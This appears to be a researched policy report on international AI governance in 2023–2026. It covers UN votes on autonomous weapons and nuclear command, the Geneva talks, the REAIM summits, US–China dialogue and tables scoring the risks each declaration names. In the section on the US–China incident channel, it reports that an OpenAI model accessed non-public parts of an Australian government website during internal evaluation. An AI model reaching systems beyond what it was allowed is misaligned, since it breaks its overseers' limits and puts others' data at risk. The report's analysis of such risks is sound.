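| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 177 |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 169 |
| Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 177 |

The 2024 figures are from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Fewer states voted in favour in November 2025, but eight fewer took part, and the number in favour recovered along with attendance in December. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in the 2026 committee vote, seven more than the year before and two more than in 2024. Support has therefore been very high and roughly flat.

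The larger change was that the United States and Israel voted against the text in 2025, joining Belarus, North Korea and Russia, the only states to oppose it in 2024. China abstained, as did Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, and Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine. India, which had voted against the first resolution in 2023, neither opposed the text nor abstained in the December 2025 plenary.

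The 2026 result shows that other countries did not broadly follow the United States when it switched sides on autonomous weapons. It is not evidence that positions are changing on nuclear command, where the governments that matter most have different reasons for resisting.

### The Geneva talks

The CCW, a 1980 treaty, restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Campaigners and many governments want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and some parties would probably have refused the mandate without it. The group had until 2026 to finish.

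The Netherlands chaired the talks and revised a "rolling text" from one session to the next. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The experts then made some progress on 5 September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. A definition determines what a later rule would cover. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that searches a town for people to kill both work without a human pulling the trigger, but most governments would want to treat them differently.

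The parties met in November for the treaty's review conference, which takes place about every five years. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a deal. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

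On 21 November, the UN conference on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most countries had supported work towards a treaty. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups had long considered Russia the main obstacle. Beatrice Fihn, who runs the advocacy group Lex International, described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

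The parties now have a definition, a draft and a date, so the phrase "dead end" in Deen's headline goes a little too far. But they also had a mandate and a date in 2023, and did not get the result that most of them wanted. Meanwhile, activists cited by the Associated Press say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. If armies come to depend on such weapons before 2028, a prohibition will be much harder to negotiate than it was this year.

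The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and any of them could have blocked the decision. None did, so they all accept that autonomous weapons are a proper subject for a possible international agreement. This is a modest point of agreement, but the 160-odd votes in the General Assembly cannot establish it.

### The REAIM summit in A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, at which governments discuss responsible military use of AI without negotiating a treaty. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed a "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in 2024.

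Spain hosted the third summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. They accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The principles are not legally binding, and most describe what a competent army would want to do anyway.

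Three months before it refused to endorse the A Coruña text, China voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution at the UN, which committed it to little more than discussion. The A Coruña text asked governments to accept principles for their own forces, and it came from a summit series that American allies run. Either difference could explain China's refusal. Its UN vote shows that it is willing to discuss military AI there, but not that it accepts particular limits.

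Later the same month, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not deal with weapons. If India had included even the milder A Coruña principles, both countries might well have declined to endorse it.

### Majorities without the weapons

Large majorities favour limits on military AI, and the states with the most relevant weapons resist them. Their resistance grows the more directly a text concerns weapons that governments already have. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states supported a general discussion of military AI in committee, but none of them supported the text on their own nuclear command systems.

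Part of the explanation is that most countries can vote for human control over nuclear weapons without changing anything they do. Costa Rica, for example, has no army. The nuclear powers would have to examine their own systems, and perhaps reveal how these work to enemies who would like to disrupt them. The majority's fear is still reasonable, because countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war that began with a software fault.

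For autonomous weapons the contrast is less sharp. Britain and France have advanced armed forces and endorsed the A Coruña principles, so military strength alone does not decide a government's position. According to Reuters, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the difficulty at that summit as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments may want responsible restrictions but do not want to be the only ones observing them. If he is right, some of the resistance comes from doubt that rivals would comply, and a government that votes no may be just as worried about the weapons as one that votes yes.

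### Naming levels

| Risk | Highest level in the civilian declarations | Level in the 2025 resolutions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 3 | Mexico's text names accidental nuclear use and demands human control |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 3 | Austria's text names an arms race and escalation, and asks for work on an agreement |
| Loss of control | 3 | 1 | Mexico's text demands human control, but is about faults and accidents |

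The table covers only the risks closest to the subject of the resolutions. A score of 3 on nuclear command means only that the text sets out an action. The nine nuclear-armed states are the states able to carry it out, and none of them voted for the resolution in committee.

The Geneva decision of November 2026 would also score 3 on autonomous weapons, although a stricter reader could give it a 2 because the agreed action is two more years of talks. It is still better evidence of agreement between rivals than Austria's resolution, which the United States and Russia opposed.

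## The United States and China in direct talks

The United States and China have endorsed few AI declarations together, but they have discussed AI's risks with each other. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. By late November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year, and their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

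The United States and China have published very little joint text from their direct talks, where no host drafts the wording for them. Each government normally issues its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and the accounts differ.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who wanted to discuss risks and countermeasures. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

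In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", meaning that a person makes the final decision to launch. Neither government offered a way to check that the other was complying.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a bargain. Neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement is more believable because each government had its own reasons to keep machines out of the decision, but for the same reason it probably changed nothing in either country's plans. A year later, neither government voted for Mexico's UN resolution, which also covered warning systems.

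The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to the aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### Beijing, May 2026

An American AI model helped to restart the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. It shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

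Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing first suspected American hype, or a pretext for keeping the technology from China. Beijing later began to worry that American firms could build powerful cyberattack tools while Chinese networks remained exposed to them.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of its content. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

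Both governments can easily support that aim because it restricts neither of them. It also covers only part of what worried Beijing about Mythos, which was held by an American company and its partners rather than a terrorist group.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that timetable. On 24 July the Chinese foreign ministry still said only that it was "willing" to work with the United States to implement the presidents' consensus on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). The clearest sign of progress came in September, when the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the next summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

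### Two texts from Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published nearly identical passages on AI. The table compares them as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
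| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Particular risks | None | None |

The matching wording suggests that officials negotiated the passage together. It is the closest thing to a joint text on AI from the Trump–Xi meetings, but it mentions no dangers.

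"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so Trump's wording does not show that the presidents plan to discuss such systems in particular. The White House said both sides agreed to use the term. But China kept "AI" in its own text, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported. The White House may have overstated China's agreement, so its reports of agreement on more important matters also need checking against the Chinese version.

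Xi said more about risk in his own remarks, including two phrases that do not appear in the shared passage. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control".

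In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios of the White House had rejected global governance of AI, and he set the same limit on these talks. "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," he wrote, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

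### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. Some observers compare it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

A recent accident shows why it might be needed. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the intrusion was an accident or an American cyberattack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that governments could mistake malfunctioning AI systems for deliberate attacks.

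Neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That threshold would exclude most software failures, but the two sides could still disagree about a case like the Australian one, where a model accessed something it shouldn't have but apparently did no damage.

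A government also has reasons not to report an incident. It would have to admit that one of its companies had made a serious mistake, and it might reveal what an unreleased model can do. It is therefore most likely to use the channel when the other side has already noticed something. Even then, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

Military accidents may need a different channel from the one for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI channel among the summit's outcomes and separately reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The published summaries do not specify which channel officers would use if, for example, an AI-guided drone strayed towards a foreign warship.

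### Shenzhen, November 2026

Describing US aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement mentions neither subject. Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that Bessent also said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, although the White House had in September described it as already established.

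Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to "guard against safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump's remarks in the same account cover bilateral relations and Taiwan, but not AI.

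Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

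In the meeting, Xi asked for coordination between the two countries, which Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions, which do differ in tone, but Trump had also moved slightly since September, from reluctance about new guardrails to accepting a minimum.

### The reported understanding on military decisions

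The most important claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent. On 20 November he told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. He put it in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
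- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These three rules would have very different effects. A ship's automatic missile defences would break the first, because no person takes part in each decision to fire. The second would probably allow them, since a single shot is unlikely to count as a major action. The third covers only the start of an operation, so a general could order an attack and leave drones to choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is still involved.

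Xinhua's readout does not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control could include them, but he has used much the same phrase about AI in general since at least September. Bessent did not refer to any written text, so the understanding is known only from his account, which he gave the day after the meeting, when he wanted to present the trip as a success. The understanding is plausible because it extends what Xi accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024. But neither government supported the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, so neither seems keen on detailed limits.

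If China confirms the understanding, it will be the first sign that the Trump administration accepts a rule like the one in Biden's nuclear statement, and it will also apply to conventional forces. Until then, the understanding shows what Washington is willing to say but is weaker evidence of what Beijing has accepted.

### Whether the dialogue met on time

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, but it isn't clear that one took place. By 17 November they had not announced a date. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there, so the governments may count that conversation as the exchange. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session of officials or experts.

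Trump and Xi can agree that guardrails are good, but only specialists can work out how to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or what an alert should contain. The two presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Where the two lists overlap

| Subject | American position | Chinese position | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | People keep control (2024) | The same | Full, though Biden made the statement for the US |
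| AI incidents | A channel for alerts | The same | Full, without a definition of an incident |
| Misuse | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" | Partial |
| Human control of AI | Human judgment "firmly in command" | AI "always remains under human control" | In wording; neither explains what it requires |
| Major military actions | A person always involved | Not in the Shenzhen readout | Reported by the US only |
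| Testing before release | An expected subject of the dialogue | Not in the September summary | None confirmed |

The two governments agree less about misuse than they appear to. In May Bessent was concerned about non-state actors, but after Shenzhen he also said that American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Beijing worries about American cyber tools that it cannot obtain. Each government fears attacks that use the other country's AI, and a promise to keep powerful models from terrorists would not address that fear.

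Xi has been most consistent on human control. He may mean that people should be able to stop a system that resists them (Chinese technical guidance already treats such resistance as a danger), or that the state should supervise AI companies closely. The Americans may mean mainly that an officer or official approves important decisions. Neither side has had to specify its meaning so far.

Experts in the two countries agree on more than their governments have said. The American experts MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting the dialogue with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. The Chinese experts aisafetychina quotes also name cyberattacks, biosecurity and infrastructure, and several add loss of control. MacCarthy and Schonander do not include loss of control among their starting topics, but they do want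 the two sides to compare ways of keeping models in safe environments.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes building on the nuclear statement by bringing in Russia, Britain and France and working out how to assess the risks in practice. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines. None of these experts speaks for a government, but Beijing allows them to discuss loss of control openly with foreigners.

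### Chips, copying and the race

The dispute over chips is the most persistent obstacle. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington will license sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, but Chinese buyers have placed few orders. In May, Lee reported that Beijing had slowed such purchases during an internal debate about becoming dependent on American technology.

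Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September three US security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, as responsible for "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The accusation makes technical exchanges harder, because a company that explains how it tests for dangerous knowledge may also reveal how its model works.

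Both countries also see AI as a contest. Two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

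### Do the talks serve other aims?

There are good reasons to doubt that the talks are mainly about safety. Bessent, an economic official, has led them for the United States, and the September discussions on AI were part of a round of trade negotiations. Both presidents also wanted to show progress while bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, and a vague promise on AI is easier to make than a concession on either.

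Each side can suspect the other of using the talks to gain an advantage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with modest limits on American capabilities. Chinese officials who read that might conclude that the United States is using safety to slow China down. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States defined alone. Americans can suspect that Beijing hopes to use the talks to get access to models like Mythos or to weaken the case for chip controls.

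MacCarthy and Schonander answer that the dialogue should avoid bargaining. Each government would describe how it tests for a few agreed risks and adopt whatever it found useful, without asking for anything in return. They would not discuss chips, open-source models or access to American models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action. The nuclear statement worked this way. McGuire, who supports tighter export controls, also thinks such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

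Events in November partly support this reply. Xi still met Trump three days after the new chip restrictions and asked for closer coordination on AI. But he gave up nothing by asking, and there is no sign yet that either side has told the other anything new.

The sceptics' argument is weakest against the incident channel. A Chinese official who needs to know whether an intrusion was a runaway test or an attack would benefit from a truthful answer, whatever Washington's motives for setting up the line. It would take the two governments little effort to name the people who answer it and agree on two or three examples of what to report. If they still haven't done this after the Miami summit, the sceptics will look more convincing.

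### Naming levels

| Risk | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Shared passage, September 2026 | Xi in Shenzhen, Chinese readout | Bessent on Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other six risks score 0 in every column. Only the first two columns are evidence of agreement, since the third is China's account and the fourth is America's.

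The nuclear statement was the hardest to score. It gets a 2 because the presidents affirmed a principle without agreeing on a step to carry it out, but a reader who counts the restraint as an action could give it a 3. Bessent's account gets only a 1 for autonomous weapons because two of his three versions concern major actions rather than how a weapon selects targets. The broadest version would deserve a 2.

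The September passage contains the most concrete joint measure in these talks, but it scores 0 in every category because the governments tied the channel to "incidents" in general rather than to specific risks.

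## Which risks every bloc names, and why others drop out

The New Delhi declaration is the only one that the United States, the EU, China, Russia and India have all endorsed, and it names no risk at level 2 or above. Yet each of them has endorsed other texts that name cyber misuse, disinformation and bias. CBRN misuse and loss of control appear in neither the New Delhi declaration nor the BRICS statement, which is the only other declaration endorsed by Russia whose full text is scored here.

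### The grid

The grid covers the joint texts in which governments named at least one risk at level 2 or above, plus New Delhi. It omits four texts in which no risk reaches level 2: the Seoul leaders' declaration, UN resolution 79/325, the G7 leaders' growth statement of June 2026 and the US–China passage of September 2026. The column for the UN's military resolutions shows the highest level in any of them, and a dash marks a risk outside their subject.

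| Risk | G7 code, Oct 2023 | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | UN 78/265, Mar 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | UN 78/311, Jul 2024 | Biden–Xi, Nov 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | BRICS, Jul 2025 | UN military, Dec 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | G7 digital ministers, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber misuse | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
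| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Bias and rights | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Jobs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Concentration | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |

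Governments name disinformation most often. It appears at level 2 or above in six of the eleven columns, and bias does so in five. People already encounter both, and the usual remedies, such as labelling synthetic images or auditing an algorithm, don't threaten any government's weapons or industrial plans.

CBRN misuse reaches level 2 in four columns, all for texts from the G7 or from summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted. China has not endorsed a joint text naming CBRN misuse since November 2023. Cyber misuse also reaches level 2 in four columns, but one of them is for the BRICS statement.

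Scores for loss of control vary the least across the documents. Governments hinted at this risk in eight of them and named it in one, the ministers' statement in Seoul. Most of the hints are general phrases about safety and human oversight, which commit a government to very little.

Jobs reached level 2 only in the UN text of March 2024 and the BRICS statement. Concentration reached it only in the Paris and BRICS statements, the two civilian texts in the grid that the United States did not support. Its reluctance is easy to understand, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

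The rows for nuclear command and autonomous weapons are nearly empty because civilian texts exclude military AI. Their zeros say almost nothing about disagreement.

### Named apart and named together

The next table shows whether each party has endorsed any joint text at level 2 or above for each of the seven civilian risks. The last two columns give the highest level each risk reaches in the New Delhi declaration, which all five parties endorsed by name, and in the UN resolutions that passed without a vote.

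| Risk | US | EU | China | Russia | India | New Delhi | UN, no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | yes | yes | own guidance only | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Disinformation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 3 |
| Bias and rights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 3 |
| Jobs | yes | member states only | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 3 |
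| Concentration | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

The evidence of real agreement is strongest for disinformation and bias. Western governments named both in the G7 code, BRICS leaders named them independently of the West, and the General Assembly named them in resolution 78/265, adopted by consensus. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States introduced the resolution and China co-sponsored it. Those two governments, at least, actively supported the text and did more than decline to object.

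All five parties have named cyber misuse as a risk, but never in the same text, and they may not mean the same thing by it. The G7 had in mind models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities, while the BRICS leaders listed fraud and cybercrime.

Russia's entries are the most fragile. Every "yes" in its column depends on the BRICS statement, because the New Delhi declaration names no risks. If that statement's phrase "computer attacks" scored 1 instead of 2, cyber misuse would no longer be a risk that every bloc has named. Russia's "no" on CBRN misuse is weak evidence that it disagrees, since it was almost certainly not invited to Bletchley. China's entry for loss of control could change too, because scoring Bletchley's "issues of control" as 2 would mean that China had named the risk in a joint text.

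The major military powers have treated the two military risks differently. The American and Chinese presidents jointly named nuclear command as a risk in 2024, but Russia and India have joined no comparable text, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution on it. None of the major military powers blocked the Geneva decision of November 2026 on autonomous weapons.

### Five clauses, five parties

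The five real clauses below, ordered from most specific to vaguest, show how quickly the blocs run out of shared language.

| Clause | Text | US | EU | India | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from models "making copies of themselves" | Hiroshima code, G7 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| A model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Seoul ministers, Australian Department of Industry | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
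| "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Bletchley, UK government | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Improper or malicious AI could "undermine information integrity" | Resolution 78/265, UN General Assembly | yes | by consensus | by consensus | yes | by consensus |
| "The importance of security in AI systems" | New Delhi, India's Ministry of External Affairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The United States and the EU share all five clauses. Adding India removes the clause on self-copying models, which leaves four. Adding China removes the one on evading oversight, and adding Russia removes the one on catastrophic harm, which leaves two. If every party must have endorsed the clause by name, only "security in AI systems" remains, which mentions no danger.

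The same clauses remain whatever order the parties are added in. Starting with Russia and China would leave two clauses immediately, and the other three parties would remove neither. The choice of clauses does matter, because all five come from texts that the United States accepted. This makes the Western list look like the full one, from which others subtract. If the BRICS warning about AGI "in the hands of a few actors" replaced the first clause, Russia, China and India would start with three clauses, and adding either the United States or the EU would remove one.

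No government is known to have rejected any of the clauses that dropped out. India does not belong to the G7, Russia did not attend Bletchley, and China never explained why it stayed off the Seoul list. This comparison measures what governments have accepted so far, which could be much less than they would accept if asked.

It could also be more than they would accept now. The Biden administration accepted four of the five clauses, and the Trump administration has endorsed only the one from New Delhi.

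### What the two countries write at home

Governments negotiate declarations, so the wording can hide what each would have written alone. Siddiqui and colleagues studied documents written mainly for domestic readers and excluded international declarations, so their results are a useful check on the grid.

Researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. They read each document line by line in its original language and tagged 430 passages by risk or policy approach. Two authors then separately judged whether the countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

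| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Bias; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions; systems nobody can explain |
| Weak | Privacy |

Neither of the strong overlaps is among the nine risks in the grid. American and Chinese officials agree most about ordinary engineering quality, which seldom makes summit headlines. The weak result for privacy also shows a flaw in the grid, which includes privacy under "bias and rights". All five parties have a "yes" in that row, but the two largest apparently don't agree on all of it.

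"Dangerous capabilities" covers several subjects. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, but China and the United States approached the danger differently. China's CAICT, a state-linked research institute, tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, and classed this as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Under Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the test was whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than the internet already does. A model with a filter that blocked a list of banned substances might pass a content test and still work out why a novice's experiment had failed.

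In 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Evidently, governments remove wording not only from declarations but also from national documents, which no foreign government has to approve.

The study found some Chinese concern about AI self-replicating and evading human control, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States. That finding is now dated, because the researchers finished in June 2024, three months before a Chinese standards committee published a framework in which it warned of AI seizing control from people.

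The American evidence is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. The study's "United States" is therefore largely the Biden administration. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages (115 of 241). The study also relied on discussion instead of formally measuring how consistently different people tagged the passages. The broad ranking is probably sound, but I wouldn't rely on the distinction between "strong" and "moderate".

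Governments can agree on a risk and still be unable to work on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint work in four areas of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It rates shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI as the most promising areas.

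Testing models for CBRN capabilities is more likely to expose secrets, because a good test can reveal what a government knows about weapons. Four of the five parties have named CBRN misuse, but it would be among the harder risks for rivals to test for jointly. Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. They class the Seoul ministers' statement as coordination. Nearly everything else in the grid is coordination at most.

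### Why the severe risks disappear

Of the 29 original endorsers of the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China endorsed both, so their presence cannot explain why the 2023 text kept the word "catastrophic" through negotiation and the 2026 text does not contain the word "risk".

The obvious difference is the number of endorsers, since 65 of New Delhi's were not among Bletchley's original ones. If every additional government can object to something, declarations with more endorsers should be weaker.

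| Text | Endorsers | Risks at level 2 or above | CBRN misuse or loss of control among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code | 8 | 4 | yes |
| BRICS statement | 10 | 5 | no |
| Seoul leaders | 11 | 0 | no |
| Seoul ministers | 28 | 2 | yes |
| Bletchley | 29 | 4 | yes |
| Paris | about 62 | 2 | no |
| New Delhi | 92 | 0 | no |
| UN 78/265 | 193 members, no vote | 3 | no |

The number of endorsers doesn't reliably predict how many risks a text names. The Seoul leaders' text, with 11 endorsers, names none, while the General Assembly's, with 193 members, names three. The number of endorsers seems to be a better predictor for severe risks, because no text with more than 29 endorsers names CBRN misuse or loss of control. But the three texts above that number also had different hosts and purposes, and two of them came later, so the cut-off at 29 may be a coincidence.

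The host's agenda explains more of what each declaration includes. Britain wanted its summit to address frontier risks, and the declaration did so. France wanted to focus on investment and public-interest AI. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft dated 30 January 2025 that already omitted severe risks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained in that article that the draft contained "absolutely nothing" about the dangers of superintelligence. Trump had been in office for only ten days, so American pressure is unlikely to explain the omission.

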